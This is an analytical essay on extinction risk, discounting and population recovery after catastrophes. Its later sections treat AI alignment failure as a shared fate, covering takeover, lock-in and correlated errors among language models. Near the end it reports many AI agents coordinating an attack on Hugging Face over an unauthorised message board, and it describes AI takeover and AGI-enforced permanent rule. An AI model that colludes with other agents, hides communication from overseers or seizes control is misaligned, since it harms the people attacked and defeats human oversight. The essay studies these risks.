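Economists have long treated possible extinction as a reason to discount the future, or to give later benefits less weight than present ones. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal made this argument in the 1970s. If extinction has a chance M each year, there is only a (1 − M)^t chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit t years from now, so M acts as a discount rate even for someone who cares equally about all generations. The argument relies only on probabilities, not on a special aversion to catastrophes.

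The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, put the risk of human extinction at 0.1% per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on an online forum, calculates that at this rate humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. It calls the 90% figure plausible but the other two much too low, because nobody knows that the rate is constant.

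Some dangers are *transition risks*, which come with a particular change and then pass. Others are *state risks*, which last as long as some condition does, as the risk of nuclear war lasts as long as nuclear arsenals. If superintelligent AI is possible, people may build it once and either survive or not, and if it is impossible, the danger was never there. Either way, it would be wrong to count the same risk again every century. This reasoning works best if there are only a few such transitions. A long series of dangerous inventions, each with its own chance of disaster, would be much like a constant hazard, and surviving one would be little evidence that people would survive the next.

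A second reason is uncertainty about the rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If someone finds annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also makes the survival of different generations more correlated, because early survival is evidence that the hazard is low. If the hazard per generation is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the correlation between the survival of generations 1 and 100 is 0.23. It would be 0.002 if people knew the hazard was 10%, and 0.10 if they knew it was 0.01%.

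In the simple model, halving this century's risk adds an expected half-century at any constant rate, so uncertainty about which rate is correct does not by itself raise the value of halving it. That uncertainty does raise the value of tackling one particular danger among many, because a lower background risk leaves a longer future to protect. The possibility that the rate will fall matters far more. Suppose this century's risk is 10%, with a 5% chance that it then falls to 0.01% per century and a 95% chance that it stays at 10% forever. Halving this century's risk gains 0.05 × 500 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 25 centuries.

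The forum reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. It calls this a subjective judgement and regards 0.5% as too low, but even 0.5% would give a gain of about three centuries. In this example, the possibility of safety contributes more than everything else once its probability exceeds about one in a thousand. Thorstad finds the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, but the probability could still be much higher than one in a thousand. His better answer is that a modest or late fall in risk isn't enough. The 500 centuries require a thousandfold reduction that comes soon and lasts, and people may be less confident of that than of some general improvement.

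### Extinction and impatience

Growiec and Prettner ask how extinction risk affects the discount rate when people also die one by one. In their model, each year a person has a chance m of dying and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. Someone who cares only about their own consumption treats the two dangers alike, because either would end their life, and so multiplies the value of that consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay.

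Someone who cares equally about all their descendants uses the factor (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) instead. If births exactly replace deaths, this reduces to 1 − M. With a 1% death rate and a 0.1% extinction risk, the selfish person discounts the future at about 1.1% per year, and the person who cares about their descendants discounts it at 0.1%. The second rate would double if the extinction risk doubled, but it would stay the same if the death rate doubled and births kept pace.

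Growiec and Prettner also consider the evolutionary perspective of a gene. From this perspective, births only partly offset deaths, because a child carries about half of each parent's genes. In every version, the discount rate includes the full extinction risk.

They derive a paradox from this. If people come to believe extinction is more likely, they will discount the future more heavily and invest less in it, including in preventing extinction. Acknowledging the danger could therefore make it worse.

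### Does acknowledging the risk weaken the incentive to reduce it?

The first part of the argument is sound. Planting a forest that matures in a century is worth less if people may not be there to enjoy it. At an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, the forest's benefits keep about 90% of their value, and at 1% they keep 37%. But the model treats M as a fixed number that nobody can affect, and preventing extinction, unlike planting a forest, changes M.

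For a planner who can change the hazard, the answer depends on what the planner can do. Using Thorstad's models, we can compare the gains, in centuries, when the present risk per century is 1% and when it is 10%:

| What the planner can do | Gain at 1% | Gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve this century's risk, if later risks stay as high | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halve this century's risk, if later risks are 0.01% | 50 | 500 |
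| Take one percentage point off this century's risk, if later risks stay as high | 1 | 0.1 |
| Halve the risk in one century, ten centuries from now | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Halve the risk in every century | 100 | 10 |

The last three rows support the paradox. A planner who learns that the risk is 10% and will never fall has less to gain from permanent safety measures or from research whose benefits arrive only after many centuries. The first row shows no effect, and in a time of perils, learning that the risk is 10% multiplies the gain by ten.

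The paradox also depends on how much risk a planner believes in at the start. A planner who believes the risk is zero has no reason to spend anything on reducing it, so acknowledging some risk can only increase the incentive at first. Growiec and Prettner themselves think that governments mostly act as if the risk were close to zero, where the paradox does not apply.

More generally, the gain from a proportional cut in the present hazard is the size of the cut times the hazard times the value of the future. When the hazard is higher, the same proportional cut removes more risk, but the future is worth less. If the hazard is constant and the planner has no other reason to discount, these two effects cancel, as in Thorstad's simple model. If the planner also discounts at a rate ρ for other reasons, such as a natural risk that nobody can reduce, the gain is proportional to M/(ρ + M), where M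 is the hazard people can reduce. This fraction rises with M, so news of a reducible danger strengthens the incentive to act. With ρ at 2% per year, for example, an increase in M from 0.1% to 1% makes a given proportional cut about seven times as valuable. News of an unavoidable danger weakens the incentive because it raises ρ, which makes the cut less valuable.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox: people might support an intervention if they believed it would lower the risk. This exception removes most of the paradox, because any serious proposal to prevent extinction is meant to lower the risk. The rest is a psychological claim that frightened people become short-sighted, for which the model provides no evidence beyond its assumptions. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33% per year in experiments and about 5% in macroeconomic models. Raising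 the extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% would add less than one percentage point to either.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the same two economists study a planner who decides whether to build AI powerful enough to transform the economy. In one version, the extinction risk rises with consumption towards a fixed ceiling. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough, the planner builds the AI only if that ceiling is very low, however much faster the economy would grow. This planner can refuse to build the AI, and a higher extinction risk makes refusal more attractive.

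## Which catastrophes reach every later generation?

Extinction from any cause prevents every later generation from existing. Whether a smaller catastrophe does lasting damage depends on what the survivors do next. People who argue for giving extinction special priority usually assume that survivors would soon replace the people who died.

### A war that kills 99%

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that going from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone is a greater loss than going from peace to the war that kills 99%, because so much history could still follow. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

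Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

The comparison depends on the unstated premise that the survivors of the smaller war would have roughly as large a future as humanity would have had without it. About 80 million of today's 8 billion people would survive. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years, a trivial delay. But if it stayed at 80 million forever, the smaller war would prevent 99% of all later lives and extinction would prevent only 1% more, which would reverse the ranking. On the total view, assuming lives are equally good in both cases, Parfit is right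 only if the survivors' future contains more than half the lives that humanity would otherwise have had. For people who care about art and science, the threshold is lower, because a permanently small population could still produce great work, though perhaps more slowly.

### Does population recover?

The economists Alexandrie and Eden call this premise Recovery and test it against standard models of how many children people have in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (working paper, 2023; chapter in the book *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). They accept, for the sake of argument, that more good lives are better no matter when people live them, and that most of those lives lie in the far future.

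Their framework starts with policymakers who care only about people alive now. These policymakers divide a safety budget so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. If one danger would kill everyone and another would kill half, the last dollar must therefore reduce the probability of the smaller one by twice as much. A donor with a little money and equal concern for all generations then chooses where to add to this spending. For that donor, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the *long-term value ratio*:

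share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost.

For extinction, the ratio is 1 because both shares are 100%. It is also 1 for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and permanently keeps the population at half the size it would have been. If the population recovers, the ratio is below 1, and it approaches 0 if almost everyone who will ever live is born after the recovery. If half the people die and the later population is 75% smaller than it would have been, the ratio is 1.5, and the donor should prefer preventing this catastrophe to preventing extinction.

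Alexandrie, summarising the chapter, distinguishes pure population shocks, which kill people but destroy little else, from all-factor shocks, which destroy people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. A plague that killed half of humanity would be close to a pure population shock. Each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages and average wealth would rise, as they seem to have done after the Black Death. The models predict different effects on family size.

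| Model | Plague kills half the people | War destroys half of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Population stays half as large; ratio 1 | Stays half as large; ratio 1 |
| Malthusian | Returns to its old size; ratio below 1 | Stays half as large; ratio 1 |
| Barro–Becker | Falls further; ratio above 1 | Stays half as large; ratio 1 |

In the social determinants model, custom fixes the number of children people want, so higher wages don't change it. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a catastrophe have more land each, so they can support larger families, and the population grows back to its old limit.

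The third model comes from the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker. A person's utility is

u = c^σ + α·n^(1−ε)·u′,

where c is their own consumption, n is their number of children and u′ is the utility of each child. The other symbols are fixed numbers that describe how much people value consumption and children. After a plague, greater wealth makes children more affordable, but higher wages make it more costly to take time off work to raise them. Alexandrie and Eden use standard values for the model, including a cost of 16% of a parent's working time per child. With these values, the population partly recovers from shocks that kill less than 13% of people, while larger shocks get worse over time. The ratio is highest for shocks that kill about 35%. They warn against concluding more from this than that such amplification is possible.

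Only the Malthusian model clearly supports Recovery, and it fits recent history badly. Fertility has fallen as people have become richer, and in many countries it is now too low to replace the population. Malthusian limits could return if evolution favours people who want large families, or if AI allows machine labour to grow until energy or land runs short.

The result for all-factor shocks is more robust because it doesn't depend on particular parameter values. Parents' choices in these models depend on their own wages and wealth. If a war kills half the workers and destroys half the factories, the survivors each have as much capital as before, earn the same wages and have as many children. But a real war would leave most of the land, so survivors would have more land each. If land matters much to production, they would recover at least partly. A smaller population might also invent things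 more slowly, which the calculation leaves out.

### Rivals to preventing extinction

If Recovery fails, saving lives today can permanently enlarge the population. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a programme that distributes bed nets against malaria and gives the people it saves their share of the world's capital. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000. Capital earns about $4,000 per person each year, which at a 10% return before depreciation implies $40,000 of capital per person. The full cost is therefore $45,000 per life, so $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. The money for the capital has to come from reduced consumption, not from other investments.

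Since one life is one eight-billionth of the present population, and Greaves and MacAskill expect 10^24 future lives, $100 adds

0.0022 × 10^24 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.75 × 10^11 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill themselves estimate that $100 yields 2 × 10^8 lives when spent on biosecurity and 300,000 when spent on asteroid detection. Alexandrie and Eden don't take their own figure literally, because it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely, even if cloning or copied minds change how people reproduce.

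The 10^24 future lives do not affect the comparison, because they multiply both sides. Bed nets do better because the biosecurity estimate implies a cost of about $60 million per present life saved. This conflicts with the framework, in which policymakers have already evened out the cost of saving present lives. If biosecurity were a thousand times more effective than estimated, the bed nets' advantage would almost disappear.

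The framework also treats each size of catastrophe as a separate danger with its own budget. In practice, money for detecting diseases lowers the chance of both small and enormous outbreaks, so a donor can't buy protection against a 35% loss alone. The ratio for a real programme is an average over many sizes of disaster. This makes programmes harder to tell apart, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction is the better choice.

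Even in the Malthusian model, a catastrophe followed by recovery can still affect every later generation. If arable land limits the population, saving land from permanent destruction raises the number of people in every later generation. The ratio for saving land is 1, the same as for extinction.

### One death and its descendants

The same reasoning applies to a single death. If nobody else has the children that the dead person would have had, a line of descendants is missing. Online discussions of longtermism contain two very different estimates of how many descendants that is. One divides 10^35 future lives equally among today's roughly 10^10 people, which gives 10^25 descendants each. The other divides humanity's expected remaining 8,200 years by a lifespan of 88 years, which gives about 93 descendants.

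Despite the gap, both estimates make extinction about ten billion times as bad as one death, because they divide the same future by the number of people alive. These equal shares are only averages, since a child's death may prevent many descendants and an eighty-year-old's prevents none. A person whose would-be partner died might have children with someone else. The estimates also assume that each generation replaces itself. If couples have 1.5 children on average, each generation is a quarter smaller than the last, so each person accounts for only 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + …, or 3, later people.

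The larger estimate has a worse problem. A future with 10^35 people is probably one where they have filled the available space and resources. In that future, the population would long since have reached the same limit with or without one death today. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this future and a 99% chance of one where resources never limit the population and only 10^13 people live. Extinction then loses 10^33 lives in expectation. One death loses about a thousand, because it affects the long-run population only in the smaller future. Extinction is therefore about 10^30 times as bad as one death.

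This is also the most serious objection to the case against Recovery. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a footnote that Malthusian futures, even if unlikely, might contain most of the expected value. Their case is strongest for someone who expects a future of modest size, with low fertility or a high hazard rate.

### How four dangers reach people

Humanity can recover from a catastrophe only if some people survive it. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) classify dangers by how they start to cause damage, how they grow to a global scale and how they reach everyone. The corresponding defences are prevention, response and resilience. Everyone shares the same fate only if a danger gets past all three defences, which is harder if the deaths come from many separate events or if isolated groups can escape.

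A single asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, could harm people everywhere. Living far from the impact would help little if crops failed worldwide, though stored food might help. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that scholars disagree about whether some human populations would survive. Astronomers have found 95% of the asteroids more than one kilometre wide, and the chance that one that size will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000.

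A pandemic may also start from one event, but it kills through a chain of infections, and people who avoid contact can escape. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics brought by European colonists may have killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could cause human extinction by itself.

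Isolation might fail against an engineered disease that spread for a long time before causing symptoms, because people could carry it into a refuge before anyone closed the doors. It might also fail against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so avoiding other people wouldn't be enough. Ord puts the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century, while Snyder-Beattie and Millett consider extinction from a biological agent extremely unlikely.

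A single decision could set off most of the explosions in a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and cause famine in countries that nobody attacked. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills over 5 billion people, and another that predicts much less smoke. A toll of 5 billion would leave roughly 3 billion survivors, with many of their cities and factories in ruins. If economic models of fertility are right, such a war could make every later generation smaller without preventing any of them from existing.

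Climate change is slow and causes many separate droughts, floods and famines, though they share one atmosphere. People have more time to adapt or move than they would after an asteroid impact. Ord and MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction is very low, but the climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one uncertain model, very high carbon dioxide levels break up low clouds, which adds another 8°C of warming. Climate change seems more likely to affect all later generations through a permanent loss of farmland. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also think climate change and nuclear war are unlikely to cause extinction and consider pandemics a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

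Any of these dangers could leave people more exposed to another. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. Groups that live far apart may also rely on the same supplies of food and power, so a breakdown in one place can threaten them all.

### Ten refuges

Suppose humanity builds ten refuges, each with an independent 50% chance of failing in a catastrophe. The chance that all ten fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of an event that reaches them all, perhaps because they share a supplier or because someone infected the crews before the doors closed. Each refuge's chance of failing rises only to 52.5%, but the chance that all ten fail rises to

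0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^10 ≈ 5.1%.

| Refuges | All fail, no shared event | All fail, with a 5% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The first few refuges help a great deal. Building a second lowers the chance of total failure by almost 24 percentage points, but building an eleventh lowers it by less than 0.05 points. By then, working on the shared event is far more useful, because reducing its probability from 5% to 4% lowers the chance of total failure by almost a full point.

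### Settling space

Settlements on other planets would be refuges too, but only if they could survive without Earth. A town on Mars that needed spare parts from Earth would outlast an asteroid impact on Earth only until its machines broke. A self-sufficient settlement would be safe from most of the dangers described so far, because an impact or a nuclear winter affects one planet, and a disease can reach another only if a carrier survives the journey. The distances between stars would also make interstellar war much harder.

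A few dangers might still cross those distances. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses the fear that a particle physics experiment could trigger a phase transition, a change in the state of space. In theory the change would spread at close to the speed of light, so a warning could arrive only just before it. Under leading theories, the risk from present experiments is zero, and cosmic rays have long collided at much higher energies without causing such a disaster. Self-copying weapons that could travel between stars might be another such danger, though nobody knows whether anyone could build them.

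If a catastrophe can spread between settlements, each new settlement adds a place where one could start. Suppose each settlement has a 50% chance of failing for local reasons and a 1% chance of starting a catastrophe that kills everyone everywhere. The chance that nobody survives is about 50% with one settlement, 7% with six, and 63% with a hundred. Adding settlements makes humanity safer only while it reduces the risk that all of them fail locally by more than it increases the risk of a catastrophe that spreads.

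Settling space could also affect how many people live, even if it did nothing for safety. As the universe expands, each year of delay puts about 0.00000002% of the galaxies we could otherwise reach permanently out of range. Alexandrie and Eden reason that settling galaxies sooner would permanently increase the population if the number of reachable galaxies eventually limits it. But avoiding a year's delay would be worth only as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one in five billion. They note that earlier work generally finds reducing extinction risk much more cost-effective than speeding up space settlement.

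### Could another species succeed us?

Even human extinction might not be a total loss if another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, because on the total view, good lives count equally whichever species lives them. AI systems might also succeed humanity, though their value would depend on what they were like. Either possibility would be little comfort to someone who wants to preserve humanity itself.

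Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, and any successor species would do as well as humans would have done and last until the end. If successors arise at random, with an average wait of 100 million years, human extinction would eliminate about 10% of the value of the future, nearly all of it during the wait. With an average wait of ten billion years, it would eliminate about 95%, because a successor would probably never appear.

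We can't tell from the evidence which figure is closer. Humans are the only known case of intelligence evolving, and anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did, however rare it is elsewhere. The cause of extinction also matters. A virus that killed only humans would leave the other apes alive, and a successor might evolve from them sooner than from whatever survived a large asteroid. Mirror bacteria could destroy much of the animal and plant life from which any successor would have to evolve.

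## Is AI alignment a shared fate in the same way?

An asteroid does its damage once, but after a failure of AI alignment, the AI systems or people in command of them could keep shaping the world for as long as anyone lives in it. This would link the fates of later generations only if the outcome lasted, and people disagree about whether it would.

### What a failure of alignment could decide

AI companies mostly train their systems to do the tasks users set, in the way users want, and to refuse some harmful requests. Aligning a system with human values would be harder, because people disagree about values and examples of a just society are harder to collect than examples of a good email. Aligning a system with the values people would hold after long reflection would be harder still. An AI that runs a tobacco company's marketing as instructed is aligned in the commercial sense, but perhaps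 not in the other two.

The alignment failure most like an asteroid strike is an AI takeover that causes human extinction. AI systems whose aims conflict with ours would gain control, then kill everyone or leave people without the means to live. No later human generation would be born. Unlike an asteroid strike, the takeover would probably leave a working civilisation, run by machines.

AI could also cause *lock-in*, in which a set of values or institutions persists for an extremely long time. The values might be those of the AI systems or of a small group of people who control them. Lock-in mainly determines how well later people live. It could also determine who exists, because whoever is in control might choose how many people and digital minds to create, and what they are like.

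People could lose control to AI gradually, without a takeover. Companies, armies and governments would hand over one decision after another because those that refused would fall behind. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its user asked. But a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them, and in time people may be unable to take the decisions back. The loss would first affect how well people live. If they also lost control of land and food, it would affect how many of them there were. Each generation would inherit a little less control than the last, rather than all of them being struck by a single event, and the early ones might live very well.

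### How an order could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill quotes this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A locked-in world can keep changing under this definition, as long as it stays within a narrow range of paths.

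MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that could easily have failed to happen, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

No order has lasted that long. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials reinterpret the founders' rules, and invasions or new technologies disrupt what remains. The argument for lock-in is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change one at a time.

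MacAskill retells the central case from *AGI and Lock-in*, in which one power dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It gives the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or attack can destroy them all. The working copies may change as they learn, so the dominant power regularly reloads the original to check that they still pursue the original goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

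Exact copying prevents an AGI's goals from drifting, and an AGI that need not die needs no successor. Control of the police and army guards against revolt. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

Rulers might also live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. In one of MacAskill's examples, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his mind. Or rulers could design later generations to approve of the regime, so it would not need to spy on them. Outside shocks would become rarer if one power ruled everywhere, if defence became permanently easier than attack, or if no important technology remained to invent.

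An order need not have all this in place at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. If that chance halves with each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of lasting twenty, or about ten million years. It will eventually fall, but it may last far longer than any state in history.

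Storing exact copies makes this a shared fate, because it protects the founders' mistakes from drift as well as their values. If they specified the constitution badly, every copy enforces the same error, and checking the copies against the original won't reveal it.

### Would values keep drifting?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to lock-in, meaning societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he counts this among the weakest parts of his case, calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

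Societies have changed constantly, which seems to support the sceptics. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that constant change can end, but friction stops the ball, and it is disputed whether AI would have a similar effect on societies. A social order that never adapts may lose to rivals that do, so much depends on whether one power can dominate the world first. Reloading the original version also corrects only the changes that its makers thought to test for.

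A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each generation lives under either good or bad institutions, with even odds at the start, and in each generation there is a chance s that the institutions switch from one kind to the other. Every generation then has a 50% chance of good institutions, whatever the value of s. So lock-in, which corresponds to a tiny s, doesn't change the expected value of the future here. It only makes the generations' fates more alike. The correlation between the fates of two generations that are t generations apart is

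(1 − 2s)^t.

This is also the share of an early improvement that survives. If someone raises the first generation's chance of good institutions by one percentage point, the chance for a generation t steps later rises by (1 − 2s)^t points. With a very long future, the total gains are as follows:

| Chance of a switch per generation | Correlation, generations 1 and 100 | Extra good generations from one point at the start |
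|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 for every 100 generations that live |

With AI alignment, unlike with extinction, the correlation directly measures how long an early improvement lasts. People who expect values to keep drifting therefore have little reason to work on the quality of the far future, while those who expect values to lock in soon have a strong reason to.

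MacAskill would reject the assumption of even odds for dictatorships. He suspects that the people most likely to take over the world are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. If so, lock-in under a dictator lowers the expected value of every later generation. Lock-in could also do harm by stopping moral progress. If moral views improve partly because new generations question what they inherit, a society that designs its children to agree with it may never correct its mistakes.

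His other examples support his third condition less well. People who live for thousands of years would surely shape the future, but it's hard to say whether they would make it better or worse. An event can determine much of the future without giving anyone today a reason to hope for it or fear it.

### One danger or many?

People may have to solve alignment repeatedly, because developers keep replacing their AI systems with more capable ones, and a method that works on one system may fail on its successor. If each new generation of systems has a 2% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure over fifty generations, which could take much less than a human lifetime, is 64%. Later people would then still be at risk even if the first powerful AI caused no such failure.

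Most failures so far have been reversible. When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer can retrain or withdraw it. The 2% covers only failures that leave nobody able to undo them.

The danger could also change over time. If well-aligned systems can help align their successors more reliably than people could, the chance of failure may fall with each generation of systems. Safety could then last for the same mathematical reason that a dictatorship could. But a subtly misaligned system might pass its aims to the successor it helps to train, in which case the later failures would all stem from the first instead of arising independently.

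### Do AI systems fail together?

Many AI systems will also exist at the same time. Suppose ten companies each run one system, and each system has a 10% chance of turning against its users. Whether independent failures would be safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster.

| Failures needed for a disaster | Chance if independent | Chance if all fail or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Any one system | 65% | 10% |
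| At least six | 0.015% | 10% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If one rogue system is enough to end civilisation, it's better for alignment failures to coincide than to occur independently. But independence is far better if the sound systems can contain the faulty ones, and plans in which AI systems check each other's work rely on failures being independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer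 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when their makers and designs differed.

These shared errors weaken the checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

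Two models may give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers attract most models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each, and for each pair of models used the other 36 to estimate how often models would choose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the greatest possible agreement, pairs scored about 0.17 if their ordinary writing was very similar in structure and 0.09 if it was very different. They measured this similarity with a compression program, which can shorten two texts more when they share patterns. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared failures, although the study didn't test whether a group of models chosen this way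 performs better.

Other studies show that extra models can add little protection. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, averaging three of them reduces the variance by 53%. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

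*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of legal knowledge in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote might have lost because it included weaker models. Stronger evidence that the models fail together is that all fifteen were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each had failed independently on as many as 40% of them, all fifteen would have failed together on about one question in a million. Still, their fate was far from fully shared, because at least one model had the right answer on nearly every question, although it was difficult to know which one to trust.

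Buying AI models from several companies may not do much to reduce the risk that they fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

All of these results could have a less worrying explanation, which is that models make the same mistakes because some questions are hard. Two students can both miss the hardest question in an exam without thinking alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) analysed data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues; the two papers share an author. They estimated how difficult each question was and measured how much agreement remained after accounting for it. The correlation shrank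 substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method classifies the affected questions as hard, and the correlation seems to vanish. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with forty closely related programs that predicted people's incomes. The programs looked independent when analysed as a group on their own, but turned out to be strongly alike when the researchers added other kinds of program to the comparison. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show which explanation is right, and prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any correlation.

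The two explanations differ less than they seem to in what they imply about shared fate. Tainted food explains why Reichenbach's two actors are ill, but both are still ill on the same night. Similarly, if aligning a very capable system is simply a hard problem, every company may fail at it, even if their systems share no peculiarity. The explanation matters more for the remedy. More varied systems would help with a shared blind spot, but a hard problem would remain until somebody solved it.

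A wrong answer about Colombian law is also a failure of knowledge, whereas misalignment is a failure of aims. Companies train their systems on similar text and reward similar behaviour, so the systems might come to share aims as well as errors, but these studies did not test that. In August 2026, the testing organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research described an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many OpenAI agents had coordinated the attack over an unauthorised message board. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, most of the activity came from a single internal prototype. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of one model can go wrong together, but weak evidence about the systems of rival companies. As far as aims are concerned, a million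 copies of one model are closer to one system than to a million separate systems.

### Would a world of unaligned AI have value?

The total view would count the lives of AI successors just as it counts human ones if they were conscious, but nobody knows whether they would be. Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once, which is some reason to think so. Octopuses are plausibly conscious, yet the last ancestor they shared with humans was a very simple animal. AI systems trained on human writing might also care about some of the things people care about, and even one with a strange aim, such as making paperclips, might find satisfaction in pursuing it. But intelligence may not require consciousness, and AI systems that cared nothing for well-being might create vast numbers of minds that suffered.

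Aligned AI would not necessarily fill the future with happy minds. Few people have that goal, and most would probably use AI to make themselves and their families richer. The number of conscious AI systems might then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper to run than unconscious ones, so it could be much the same whether or not the systems were aligned.

This uncertainty changes the comparison with an asteroid. MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance of another species rebuilding civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the universe at around 50%. There is little evidence for either guess, but if both chances were 50%, the region would have only a 25% chance of staying empty. If those other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction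 would then be worth a quarter as much as it would be if nobody could replace us.

Suppose a human future is worth 100. With these figures, the asteroid leaves an expected value of 75. An AI takeover leaves whatever the AI civilisation is worth:

- If the AI systems are not conscious, the future is worth 0. This is worse than the asteroid, because the machines occupy the room that another species or aliens might have used.
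- If they are conscious and live as well as people would have, it is worth 100, and on the total view the long-term future loses nothing.
- If these two cases are equally likely, the expected value is 50, so the takeover loses twice as much as the asteroid.
- If their lives contain more suffering than happiness, the value is negative, which no asteroid could bring about.

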